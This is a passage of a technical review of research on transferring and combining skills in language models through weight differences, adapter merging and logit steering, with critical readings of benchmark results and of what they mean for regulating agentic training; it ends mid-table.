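| Using software services (API-Bank) | 13.3 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
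| Average of twelve tests | – | 75.9 | 76.2 | 80.1 |

Cao and colleagues emphasise that the new model reached about 95% of the performance of Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta post-trained in the ordinary way, but comparing it with its donor, Llama 3 Instruct, is more informative. The donor also reached 95%, because its post-training was less thorough than Llama 3.1's. So the transfer preserved almost all of the donor's performance, but the newer base model barely improved on it. The 8-billion-weight results fit this reading. On API-Bank, the new model scored 51.9%, close to its donor's 48.9% and far below Llama 3.1 Instruct's 82.1%.

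Across more than 500 results for each model size, Cao and colleagues found that a simple sum predicts the outcome well:

$$\text{score}(B + A' - A) \approx \text{score}(B) + \text{score}(A') - \text{score}(A)$$

Actual scores were about 98% of the predicted ones. Since the two base models perform similarly on most tests, the prediction is largely that the recipient will do as well as the donor.

Skill can also be transferred from a newer model to an older one. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, added Llama 3.1's post-training to the older Llama 3 base model with 8 billion weights. The resulting model scored 44.7% on competition mathematics, compared with 28.8% for Meta's own Instruct version of Llama 3. A model can therefore gain skills from training that nobody had done when its developer declared it.

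Some of the jumps in the table overstate how much skill moved. The 70-billion-weight base model scored 1.3% on school mathematics, while the 8-billion-weight version scored 50.0%. The larger model surely knows at least as much arithmetic, so it probably failed to give its answers in the form the test expected, and the added difference corrected that. The same may be true of API-Bank, where the larger base model also scored lower than the smaller one.

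### Moving reasoning by itself

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to isolate what RL teaches. They took two public versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, one trained on school mathematics problems by SFT and the other trained on the same problems with the RL method GRPO. Subtracting the first from the second should cancel what both learned from the problems and leave what RL added:

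$$v_{reason} = \theta_{RL} - \theta_{SFT}$$

They added this vector at full strength to Qwen2.5-Instruct, Alibaba's general-purpose version. With 1.5 billion weights, the results were:

| Test | Recipient | With the vector | With the vector and a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.1% | 47.7% | 50.0% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 54.9% | 57.1% | 59.2% |
| BigBenchHard (logic and similar puzzles) | 6.7% | 16.9% | 19.0% |

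The headline gains of 4.9, 4.3 and 12.3 points come from the last column, where the prompt also included the instruction "think step by step". Zbeeb and colleagues report no scores for the unmodified recipient with the same prompt, so it is unclear how much that instruction alone would have raised the scores.

The gains from the vector alone are 2.6, 2.2 and 10.2 points, each from a single run. On HumanEval, 2.2 points is about four problems out of 164. The gain on BigBenchHard is large, but the recipient started below the roughly 11% that random guessing would score on these tasks, which again suggests it was failing to answer in the right form. The recipient with 7 billion weights started at 27.3%, and the vector added only 0.9 points. There was also little skill to transfer. On GSM8K, the smaller RL-trained donor scored 46.8% even with the prompt, less than two points above the recipient.

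The controls offer some support. Subtracting the vector from the recipient cut its GSM8K score to 33.4%. Adding the vector at full strength helped more than adding it at half or one and a half times that strength. Adding the vector alone also raised scores by 2.6 to 3.7 points on versions of the problems with harder numbers, typos and stray digits, or shuffled sentences. But the subtraction test is limited evidence, because moving the weights in an arbitrary direction might also have lowered the score. Ilharco and colleagues tested for this in their work on toxicity by subtracting a random vector of the same size, but Zbeeb and colleagues report no such test.

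*Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (Horoi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence, because the model receiving the skill clearly lacked it. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 base model into Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Nvidia then trained into Nemotron-Nano, a model that is good at hard mathematics. The research institute AI2 trained the same base model into Tulu 3, which is not good at it. Horoi and colleagues subtracted the weights of Llama 3.1 Instruct from those of Nemotron-Nano and added the difference to Tulu 3.

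Tulu 3's average on six difficult benchmarks rose from 20.7% to 62.8% without any training, which closed 88% of the gap to Nemotron-Nano's 68.5%. (Horoi and colleagues report averages of 29.3%, 63.3% and 69.7%, which do not match their six scores.) Tulu 3's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 4.6% to 55.9%. Wrongly formatted answers are a less likely explanation here, because Tulu 3 already followed instructions well enough to solve 39.6% of an easier set of problems.

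Horoi and colleagues also tried aligning the two branches first. They reordered Tulu 3's neurons to match Llama 3.1 Instruct's, much as *Git Re-Basin* does. They also rotated and rescaled the internal coordinates of Tulu 3's attention layers. The best version raised the average score only from 62.8% to 64.0%, so the branches had evidently stayed well aligned through separate post-training.

*ReasonAny* (2026), however, reports that ordinary methods of merging a reasoning model with a specialist in another field typically damage both the reasoning and the specialist skill. The six benchmarks in the Tulu 3 experiment measure abilities the model gained, so a developer would also need to test for any it lost.

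### Why the models have to be related

According to Zbeeb and colleagues, a transfer requires two models with the same architecture and compatible tokenizers, and ideally a shared pre-trained ancestor. The architectures must match because the weights are added position by position.

A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. The model has a row of weights for each number. If 512 stands for "book" in the donor model and "bridge" in the recipient, adding the donor's weights to the recipient applies what the donor learned about "book" to "bridge".

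The two models need a shared ancestor, and *GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why for adapters. Training fits an adapter's matrices $A$ and $B$ to the values that one base model passes to each layer. Another base model produces different values for the same sentence, so the adapter applies a different correction from the one it learned. Full-size task vectors have the same problem because they also act on the values passed from earlier layers.

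Even a shared ancestor isn't always enough. Lin and colleagues treated five checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, as if they were five versions of a product. Checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 come from the long first stage of pre-training on general web text, and 4 and 5 from a short second stage with more science and mathematics. They fine-tuned each one on the same mathematics data and then added the resulting differences to the other checkpoints. The table shows GSM8K scores for two of the recipients:

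| Difference added | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 65.5% |
| From checkpoint 1 | 32.0% | 19.6% |
| From checkpoint 2 | 39.8% | 17.3% |
| From checkpoint 3 | 60.4% (its own) | 70.3% |
| From checkpoint 4 | 22.6% | 77.1% |
| From checkpoint 5 | 24.0% | 75.5% (its own) |

Adding the weight difference from fine-tuning the nearest checkpoint to the final model worked slightly better than fine-tuning the final model itself, while differences from early checkpoints destroyed most of its abilities. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the two models are close and linearly connected, meaning that mixtures of the two also work well. Belonging to the same family is therefore a poor guide to whether a skill will transfer. Llama 3 and 3.1 are evidently close enough, but two checkpoints of one model may not be.

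Further training can repair a bad transfer. Lin and colleagues added the difference from checkpoint 1 to the final checkpoint, which then scored 19.6%. Fine-tuning raised the score to 78.6%, above the 75.5% from fine-tuning alone. Transfers can also speed up later training. But under a rule that covers fine-tuning, the developer would have to declare that extra run.

### Between model families

Researchers have proposed several ways around these conditions. Most of them translate the donor's change into terms that fit the recipient. Dinh and colleagues do this for two related models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, a version that also reads images. They pass the same text through both and record the inputs to each layer, with one row per token, as $X_S$ for the source model and $X_T$ for the target. They then find the matrix $T$ that best converts one into the other:

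$$X_T\,T \approx X_S$$

Replacing $A$ with $AT^{\top}$ lets the adapter process the new model's activations roughly as if they came from the old one. Dinh and colleagues use the translated adapter only as a starting point for further training on the target model. This starting point beat random initialisation on most of their tasks. If adapters need retraining even between these two closely related models, copying an adapter unchanged is unlikely to work between unrelated ones.

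*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) uses a few labelled examples to find which way training would move each of the recipient's weights, and discards the parts of the task vector that point the other way. For both image models and language models, this avoided much of the harm from adding one model's task vector directly to another of the same kind with different pre-training.

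Matching models of different shapes takes a more elaborate method. *Transport and Merge* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares how the neurons of a large model and a small one respond to the same inputs. It expresses each of the small model's neurons as a blend of similar ones in the large model, then uses these blends to overwrite part of the small model's weights. This improved small models for languages such as Cantonese, Malay and Thai, and for some specialised subjects. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) reports moving task vectors between models of different widths, and *Cross-LoRA* (2025) reports moving adapters among Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, both without further training.

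The clearest figure for the loss comes from image classifiers. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (Park and Cho, 2026) records how fine-tuning changes how closely a model matches a set of pictures to a set of captions, then edits a different model's last layer to produce the same changes, without moving any weights between models. When a model received two tasks from two other models, it kept 80% and 74% of the improvement it got from its own records of those tasks, a loss of about a quarter. The method requires both models to classify pictures by how well they match captions. An agent's behaviour over many steps has no equally simple summary, and none of these papers on moving skills between families tests agents.

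### Dormant skill and absent skill

A transfer may add a new skill to a model or bring out one the model already has. The experiments above seldom distinguish the two, but the case of a theorem prover that lost its ability to use tools shows that the difference can matter a great deal.

Goedel-Prover-V2 writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Its developers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, then used reinforcement learning. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that training on the examples alone had nearly eliminated the model's ability to use tools. Its function-calling accuracy was 4.6%, compared with 89.4% for Qwen3-32B.

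They first tried merging the prover with Qwen3-32B, changing the proportions in steps of 10%. As Qwen's share grew, tool calls came back but the ability to prove theorems declined, and no mixture was strong at both. This is real counter-evidence to the hope that a merge will simply combine two models' strengths. It is weaker evidence against transferring a skill, however. Because the prover descends from Qwen3-32B, mixing the two in a straight line gives

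$$(1-s)\,\theta_{prover} + s\,\theta_{Qwen} = \theta_{Qwen} + (1-s)\,(\theta_{prover} - \theta_{Qwen}).$$

The sum contains no separate vector for tool use. Raising $s$ just undoes more of the mathematical training. (Chung and colleagues mixed the weights along a curve, but for models this closely related the difference should be slight.)

Fine-tuning worked far better. Chung and colleagues trained the prover on 100 recorded proof attempts in which the model searched a library of theorems. They selected these examples for quality from a pool of 18,000 that they had built using both models, and trained on each one 128 times, so the effort was larger than the number 100 suggests. Function calling recovered to 83.8%. The share of problems solved on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems, rose from 21.5% to 25.8%, while the score on another set of proofs fell from 84.0% to 82.0%.

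Chung and colleagues conclude that the mathematical training had suppressed the skill without erasing it. A hundred examples of theorem searches could hardly teach a model to call weather services and databases from nothing, and training on all 18,000 examples gave no further improvement. They also point out that the model had practised with calls in XML but passed a test in JSON. This part of the argument is weak because their training prompt asks for JSON inside XML tags.

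The recovery was also incomplete. The retrained prover could call tools again, but when none of the available tools suited a request, it correctly refrained from calling one in only 21.7% of cases, compared with 80.0% for Qwen3-32B. The test covered single calls, not long tasks.

Dormant skill is a problem for a regulator even without merging. A complete record of the prover's specialised training would list only formal mathematics, and the model would show almost no tool use when tested. A regulator would need to know the training history of Qwen3-32B to suspect how easily the skill could return. A declaration meant to show that a model has had no agentic training therefore has to cover the models it was built from as well as its latest training run.

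The prover's recovery doesn't show that a base model with no agentic training in its history could learn tool use from 100 examples. Such a model might still have some of the abilities it needs. *Darwin Family* (2026) cites research suggesting that the core mechanisms of reasoning form largely during pre-training, and web text includes plenty of code, manuals and command-line sessions.

The OLMo results suggest that a transfer can fail when the recipient lacks prerequisite abilities. Adding checkpoint 5's fine-tuning to checkpoint 3 gave no improvement, although checkpoint 3's own fine-tuning raised its score from 24.4% to 60.4%. The distance between the checkpoints can't fully explain this, because adding checkpoint 3's fine-tuning to checkpoint 5 helped a little. A plausible explanation is that checkpoint 5 could already do most of the mathematics, so its fine-tuning added only the last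 part, which was no use to a model without the rest. Similarly, if a donor could plan and recover from errors before its agentic training, the resulting task vector may not contain those abilities.

### From single tool calls to long tasks

The Llama experiments come closest to giving agentic skill to a base model without post-training. Adding the difference to Llama 3.1's base version enabled it to call functions about as well as the donor, but the tests covered only short exchanges. Tool use also appears to transfer less reliably than many other skills. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues continued pre-training Llama 3.1 on a new document and then added the Instruct difference. The 8-billion-weight model's general knowledge score stayed within 0.1 points of Llama 3.1 Instruct's, but its function-calling score was 56.5% instead of 67.9%, the largest drop on any test.

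*AgentCPM-Explore* is the only one of these studies to train a long-horizon agent, but it doesn't test transfer to an untrained model. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model to research questions on the web. Imitating recorded searches made the model better at research but worse at general skills such as following complex instructions, so they merged the fine-tuned model with the original before starting RL. The merged model scored 60.1% on GAIA, a set of questions that need several steps of research, and RL raised this to 63.9%.

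This shows that a merged model can be a good agent and can learn more from RL afterwards. It is weak evidence about the effect of the merge itself, because Chen and colleagues give no benchmark scores for the fine-tuned model before merging. More importantly, they did the agentic training on a copy of the same model they later merged it with. They merged the two to recover general skills, much as *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) merges a newly tuned model with its original to preserve reasoning.

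Developers can thus move instruction-following and mathematical reasoning between closely related models, in the best cases keeping most of the benefit. None of these studies runs the corresponding experiment for long-horizon agency, which would add the difference in weights between a capable agent and its starting model to a sibling with no agentic training, then test the result on tasks with many steps. The transfer to Tulu 3 makes success plausible when the sibling is close and already capable, but the heavy losses on multi-step tasks when Li, Xiong and colleagues merged finished agents are a reason not to assume it.

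## Do combined skills add up to abilities that no part had?

Most merging experiments so far have tested one skill at a time, but general autonomy requires skills to work together. An agent asked to pay a late invoice, for example, has to find the invoice among the emails, look up the supplier's payment terms on a website, check the amount against a spreadsheet and fill in a form, and each step uses the result of the previous one. A product that only switches between narrow skills may do each step on request and still fail at the whole task. Even the merged agents that slightly outscored their specialists were tested on each skill separately, so their results don't show whether they can combine skills.

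Experiments on combining skills have had mixed results. Adapters that each hold half of an answer usually fail when simply added together, but they do much better when the base model, the prompt or the adapters' own training already supplies a pattern for combining the halves.

### Two facts in two adapters

*Position: Pause Recycling LoRAs* (Chen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop inventing ways to combine adapters until they understand when combining can work. Its main test is a two-hop question, which needs two facts in sequence. One adapter learns who is married to whom, including that Narik's spouse is Frosk. Another learns where people live, including that Frosk lives in Zint. The combined model must then say where Narik's spouse lives, which means getting from Narik to Frosk and then from Frosk to Zint. The names are fictional, so the base model can't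 already know the answer.

Chen and colleagues prove that adding the two adapters will not produce this chain in a very simple transformer. It has one layer and one attention head, and training changes only the last matrix, $W$, which turns the network's internal values into scores for possible answers. A rank-1 adapter that changes one fact, using the smallest possible weights, must have the form

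$$\Delta W = \frac{(i_{new}-i_{old})\,h^{\top}}{\lVert h\rVert^2}.$$

Here $h$ is the list of internal values that the training prompt produces. The list $i_{new}$ has a 1 at the new answer and zeros elsewhere, and $i_{old}$ has a 1 at the old answer and zeros elsewhere. When a later prompt produces the values $h'$, the adapter raises the new answer's score by $s = h\cdot h'/\lVert h\rVert^2$ and lowers the old answer's score by the same amount. For the training prompt, $s$ equals 1, and for any other prompt it depends on how much $h'$ overlaps with $h$.

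The question about the home of Narik's spouse overlaps with both training prompts, so the two adapters together change the scores by

$$s_1\,(i_{Frosk}-i_{old\ spouse}) + s_2\,(i_{Zint}-i_{old\ home}).$$

Only the second term belongs in the answer. The first adapter responds to "Narik" and "spouse", and pushes the model to name a person when the answer should be a place. The second responds to the words about where someone lives, but it never receives the name Frosk. If it has also learned that Tavi lives in Oslo, it pushes towards Zint and Oslo equally. Scaling up the second adapter could correct the answer to a single question, but it would not help the model choose between Zint and Oslo. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to weighted sums and to methods that choose the weights for each input.

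The theorem depends heavily on its assumption of a one-layer network, which has no second layer to look up Frosk's home after the first has found Frosk's name. Even a single adapter trained on both facts could not chain them in such a network, so the failure has more to do with shallow networks than with merging. Real language models have dozens of layers, and they can also write "Narik's spouse is Frosk" and read it back before they answer.

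### What the adapters were missing

In their experiments, Chen and colleagues used six models with 3 to 70 billion weights and 100 chains of person, spouse and home. They combined the adapters either by plain averaging or with Arrow, a routing method that favours whichever adapter best matches the text at that point. Even when prompted to reason step by step, the models with combined adapters correctly answered fewer than 10% of the two-hop questions.

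A control experiment suggests that merging was not the main cause. When a single adapter learned both sets of facts, it answered between 0% and 11% of the questions correctly. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a similar difficulty in models from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o, again with no merging. After fine-tuning on data that included some worked two-hop examples, the models recalled the separate facts perfectly and could chain them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

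Chen and colleagues then added such examples to the adapters' training. The examples concerned other people, and each one first named the spouse and then the spouse's home. The table gives the range of scores across the six models, on questions that used real names with false facts:

| What the adapters learned besides their own facts | Arrow routing | Plain averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1–9% | 3–8% |
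| Two-hop questions with bare answers | 1–12% | 1–7% |
| Worked examples, in the spouse adapter only | 9–13% | 2–6% |
| Worked examples, in the home adapter only | 11–35% | 2–7% |
| Worked examples, in both adapters | 74–95% | 2–15% |
| Worked examples of other chains, in both adapters | 43–92% | 2–8% |

The last row matters most for the wider question. One adapter was trained on chains from a person's spouse to the spouse's place of study, and the other on chains from a person's child to the child's home. Neither was trained on chains from spouse to home, yet five of the six models answered more than 80% of those questions correctly. The adapters had evidently learned a general method of writing out one fact and using it to find the next. Chen and colleagues conclude that combining adapters is ineffective for new tasks unless the fine-tuning data already represents those tasks, but their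 result suggests that data with a similar pattern of reasoning can be enough.

Averaging failed in every row, but they used a weak version of it. Their formula averages the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately, which creates terms that mix the adapters and, with two adapters, shrinks each one's own correction to a quarter of its strength. They report no test of a better merge, such as TIES, on adapters that had learned from worked examples. Their evidence that chaining can succeed therefore comes only from a system that keeps both adapters and chooses between them as it runs.

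### Mathematics and code

Prabhakar, Li and colleagues had earlier reached a more hopeful conclusion in *LoRA Soups* (2024). They trained one adapter on mathematics and another on coding for Llama 7B, a 2023 model, and tested the combination on GSM-Hard. This benchmark has 1,319 school word problems with awkward numbers, such as pies cut into 425,558 pieces. The model has to work out what to calculate, then write a short Python program that does so.

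Their merging method, CAT, adds the full corrections and so avoids mixed terms. It also gives each adapter a separate strength in every layer $l$:

$$\Delta W^{l} = \alpha_1^{l}B_1A_1^{\top} + \alpha_2^{l}B_2A_2^{\top}$$

A short training step sets the strengths $\alpha_1^{l}$ and $\alpha_2^{l}$ on a small sample of data from both skills, while the adapters stay fixed. The base model solved 5.9% of the problems, the coding adapter 8.0%, the mathematics adapter 14.2% and the merged model 21.1%. A single adapter trained on both datasets solved 18.8%.

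Prabhakar and colleagues report that CAT beat other merging methods by an average of 43% and data mixing by 12%, both in relative terms. The lead over data mixing is 2.3 percentage points, or about 30 problems. Part of this lead may come from answer format, since merged models almost always answered in code, while the model trained on mixed data sometimes didn't. Data mixing beat every merge in a small test with three skills, but those skills were only different prompt formats.

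More important here is their argument that the merged model solved problems neither specialist could. Compared with the base model, the mathematics adapter solved 8.3 points more and the coding adapter 2.1 points more. If both still solved everything the base model had solved, together they covered at most

$$5.9 + 8.3 + 2.1 = 16.3\%$$

of the problems. The merged model solved 21.1%, so at least 4.8% must have been new. But the conclusion depends on that assumption. If fine-tuning made the specialists lose some of the base model's successes, the two could have covered up to 14.2 + 8.0 = 22.2% between them, and the merge need not have solved anything new. A count of which problems each model solved would settle this, but the paper gives only the totals.

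Even if the gain is real, the task requires a different kind of combination from the two-hop questions, because each problem contains every fact the model needs and neither adapter has to supply one that only it learned. The prompt also contained eight worked examples of solving word problems with code, which showed the model how to combine the two skills. Chen and colleagues add that GSM-Hard mostly changes the numbers in familiar problems and keeps their form. When they tried CAT on two-hop questions with Llama 7B, it answered 21% correctly, compared with about 4% for the other methods, after using half of the two-hop questions to set the adapters' strengths.

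Newer merging methods don't necessarily come closer to chaining. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, train a small link between each new adapter and the older ones. Their method averages 0.774 across four groups of tests and two models, compared with 0.499 for CAT. However, each test requires only one skill at a time, and adding an adapter requires a training pass over data from all the tasks so far.

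### Household skills written as text

*LatentSkill* (2026) comes closer to agents. Like Skill-to-LoRA, it starts from written instructions for a kind of task, but instead of training a new adapter for each set, it uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, to read the instructions and produce the weights of a rank-8 adapter for Qwen3-8B in a single pass. The hypernetwork was first trained on about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub, to produce adapters that let Qwen reproduce a document that wasn't in its prompt or complete one from a fragment. It was then trained on 737 recorded attempts by OpenAI's o3 model at household and search tasks.

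The composition test used two household skills. "Pick" covers finding an object and putting it somewhere, and "Look" covers examining an object under a lamp. The test consisted of all 31 Look tasks, 13 of them in familiar rooms and 18 in unfamiliar ones:

| Adapter | Familiar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look only | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| Pick only | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| Both adapters added together | 9 | 11 | 20 |
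| One adapter made from both texts | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| Aligned components | 11 (84.6%) | 14 (77.8%) | 25 |

For the last row, the researchers split each text into parts, such as general advice, instructions for the task and mistakes to avoid. The hypernetwork turned each part into an adapter, and the merge included the shared parts only once. Adding the two complete adapters counts the shared advice twice, which may make its effect too strong. In another test, success in familiar rooms fell from 74.3% to 22.9% when the researchers doubled an adapter's strength from 0.6 to 1.2.

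The aligned merge completed 25 of the 31 tasks, which included all 21 that the Look adapter completed. If the two were equally good, all four differences would still favour the same one in an eighth of cases. The paper's main results also give the Look skill by itself a higher score, 92.3% in familiar rooms and 66.7% in unfamiliar ones, which is 24 of the 31 tasks and only one fewer than the merge. A different adapter strength might explain the gap between 21 and 24, but a gain this small could easily vanish with better settings for the single adapter.

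The merge also did not create a new kind of ability. The Pick adapter alone completed 19 of the Look tasks, and Qwen3-8B completed about half of them with no adapter. The adapters were not independent, because a single hypernetwork made them all and had learned both skills together. The result suggests that related skills can reinforce each other when they share a common design, but it offers little evidence about two agents from separate training runs.

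### Where the pattern for combining comes from

Two conditions explain most of the disagreement: whether the base model can already combine the parts, and whether any training or prompt shows it how. In *LoRA Soups*, the prompt showed how to combine them, and a short training step tuned the merge. In *LatentSkill*, the base model could already do many of the tasks, and the hypernetwork had learned the skills jointly. The two-hop adapters failed until their own training showed how to combine the parts.

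One of Chen and colleagues' results hints that the base model matters. When the questions used fictional names and the worked examples used real ones, general-purpose Qwen models answered 5 to 11% correctly with routing. DeepSeek models that had learned from long written reasoning answered 42 to 65% correctly. The models also differ in other ways, but the gap fits the idea that a model used to writing out its reasoning needs less help to chain new facts.

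Training a model on skills separately often fails to teach it to chain them, even without merging. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used RL to train small models on operations such as inserting an item into a list. Models that practised single operations got better at those but improved little, if at all, on sequences of them, while models that practised sequences got better at both. The weakness on sequences was clearest when a task mixed insertions with deletions or required combining several earlier results. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result for mathematics, where models that mastered two skills through RL nearly always failed on problems that needed both.

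He and colleagues explain this with an upper limit on the chance of failure:

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on single operations as they occur in training. The factor $C$ reflects the length of the chain and how rare its situations were in training. If a 30-step chain contains the same mix of situations as the training data, $C$ is 30, and an error rate of 0.5% limits failures to 15%. If some situation is ten times as common in the chain as in training, $C$ can reach 300, and the limit rises to 150%, which guarantees nothing. Separately trained agents seem especially likely to have this problem. For example, a browsing agent may never have practised starting from a spreadsheet that another agent left half finished.

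He and colleagues also ran a small test of function calling. Training a model on requests that needed one call did not prepare it well for requests that needed several, but training it on requests that needed several prepared it for both. The requests that needed several calls mostly involve parallel calls, so they only partly resemble a long chain of actions.

It is less clear how much training a model needs once it has the parts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that RL can teach a model new skills by composing ones it already has. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, fine-tuned a small model on arithmetic problems of two to five steps, then used RL on problems of six to nine steps. RL helped the model choose among the ways of reasoning it had already learned and carry them out better on longer problems, but they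 saw no new ones emerge. In both papers, the model had further training on its combined skills, which a plain merge does not provide. *Efficient Compositional Multi-tasking for On-device Large Language Models* (2025) notes which merging methods rely on extra examples of the combined task. Success with such examples is weaker evidence that the separate parts were enough.

### Chaining outside the weights

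An ordinary program can also do the combining. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) studied harnesses, programs that manage what a model sees and does at each step. In their preferred design, the model writes code that cuts a long task into pieces and sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model. They used RL to train a 30-billion-weight Qwen model on short tasks. With the harness, it performed nearly as well on versions 2 to 64 times as long, while the model without a harness improved much less. This still took training, since the model had to learn how to divide the work. The model also combined its own skills rather than those of separate adapters.

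For the question about Narik, a very simple program could ask the first adapter for the spouse's name, put "Frosk" into a new question and send that to the second. *Efficient Compositional Multi-tasking* includes a baseline that works this way, passing one adapter's output to another. A product containing both skills may therefore still succeed even if a merged model fails to chain them. The developer can write the chain in advance when the sequence is fixed, but an agent with an open-ended goal has to work out which skill comes next. None of these experiments tests whether separately trained agents can do that over a long task once combined.

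## Can a side model turn a declared model into an agent?

A trained side model can learn to choose the next step, whereas a fixed program needs its sequence of steps written in advance. Some side models adjust a large model's choice of each next word. These transfer some skill at long reasoning, but experiments so far have not tested them on agent tasks. Other side models plan and delegate the work to larger models. These do well on agent benchmarks, although much of their success comes from the larger models and ordinary software.

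### Shifting each next word

Before a language model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, changed the scores before this step:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(s_{large}+s_{tuned}-s_{untuned}\big)$$

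Here $s_{large}$ is the large model's list of scores, and $s_{untuned}$ and $s_{tuned}$ are a small model's lists before and after tuning. Developers use the same subtraction on weights to move skills between related models, but here it applies to outputs, so the large and small models can differ in size and shape.

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, give an example in which a large model is about to continue its reasoning with "Now" or "We". The shift makes "Wait" the most likely word instead, and the model goes back to check its work. With made-up scores, the sum looks like this:

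| | "Now" | "We" | "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Small model, tuned | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Small model, untuned | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| **Combined score** | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Probability before the shift | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Probability after the shift | 24% | 9% | 67% |

Adding scores is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. For each word $w$,

$$p(w)\ \propto\ p_{large}(w)\times\frac{p_{tuned}(w)}{p_{untuned}(w)}.$$

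In the example, tuning raised the small model's probability of "Wait" from 6% to 63%, so the software multiplies the large model's probability by about ten, then rescales the total to 100%. Words whose probabilities tuning didn't change in the small model keep roughly the large model's odds, which preserves the large model's knowledge.

Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and its chat version to steer the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 base model. On average, this closed 88% of the gap between the large base model and Meta's large chat model. The steered model matched the large chat model on toxicity and beat it on truthfulness in open-ended answers, but scored lower on multiple-choice questions about truthfulness, at 59.2% against 68.3%. Steering raised the base model's score on school mathematics from 9.6% to 32.0%, closing about half the gap to the large chat model's 51.8%.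 It closed less of the gap on coding. A small coding model raised the large model's score on one test from 62.0% to 70.7%, barely above the 68.9% that the small model scored alone and far below the 89.2% of a large model tuned directly on code.

Liu and colleagues also steered a large model with a small one that had learned to put its final answer after four hash symbols. The large model had never been taught this format, but more than 99.7% of its answers then followed it. A small model could presumably get a large one to format tool calls correctly in the same way, though a correctly formatted call can still be the wrong one to make.

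### How much reasoning transfers

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5-billion-weight model that had learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1. This raised the large model's average score on six tests of mathematics, science and coding from 35.0% to 42.5%. The pair also beat the small model, which scored 33.1% alone. A 32-billion-weight model fine-tuned directly on the same kind of reasoning scored 60.2%, so steering closed about 30% of the gap. Steering with small models trained by RL added only 1.7 to 2.9 points on two competition tests, less than one problem out of 30.

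In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that larger side models transferred more of the benefit of RL. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 68.6% without RL and 81.3% after direct RL training. Steering the model without RL raised its score to 79.0% with a pair of 7-billion-weight models and to 80.7% with a 14-billion-weight pair. On harder competition problems, the 14-billion-weight pair recovered 62% of the benefit of direct RL. A 1.5-billion-weight pair helped much less, although a mismatch in prompts may explain part of the difference.

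They also offer a reason why the method works. They fed answers written by RL-trained models, token by token, to the corresponding models without RL training. More than 95% of the time, the untrained model's first choice for the next token was the one the trained model had written. The differences were concentrated where the trained model tried another approach, checked a result or went back. If RL mostly changes the choices at these points, a small model can supply them and the large model can write the rest.

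It is uncertain whether that holds for agents. A large model trained on plenty of mathematics already has most of what it needs to solve a problem, but its training data may include few examples of recovering from a failed booking or an unexpected error message. The shift can favour an action to which the large model already gives some probability, but when the large model gives little probability to any suitable action, the small model has to supply the whole decision, and it may not have learned to do so either.

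Steering can also combine skills. In *Universal Reasoner*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained small reasoning modules whose scores are added to those of a frozen model. Several modules for different tasks can be combined by adding all their scores. This resembles merging by task arithmetic, except that the modules remain separate and have to run on every request.

### Small planners and large workers

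A side model can also work through ordinary text, and in the simplest version it only gives advice. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used RL to train small open models to write advice for each task. A larger model reads the advice and acts, and the advisor's reward depends on the result. They trained one advisor with a cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini, then paired it with GPT-5.2, whose accuracy on tax calculations rose from 67.2% to 85.6%, though the test had only 25 cases. On software repair, another advisor reduced the average number of steps taken by Gemini 3 Pro, which was already an agent, from 31.7 to 26.3 without affecting its success rate.

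A planner has more control. It decides what to do next, calls a tool or a larger model, reads the result and decides again. NVIDIA's version is an 8-billion-weight planner, which Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, trained from Qwen3-8B with GRPO on tasks that could take up to 50 turns. The reward favoured correct results, low cost, speed and the user's preferred tools. Besides web search and a program for running code, the planner could call other models, including GPT-5. The tests were Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many subjects), FRAMES (factual questions) and τ²-Bench (customer service):

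| Planner | Can call other models? | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
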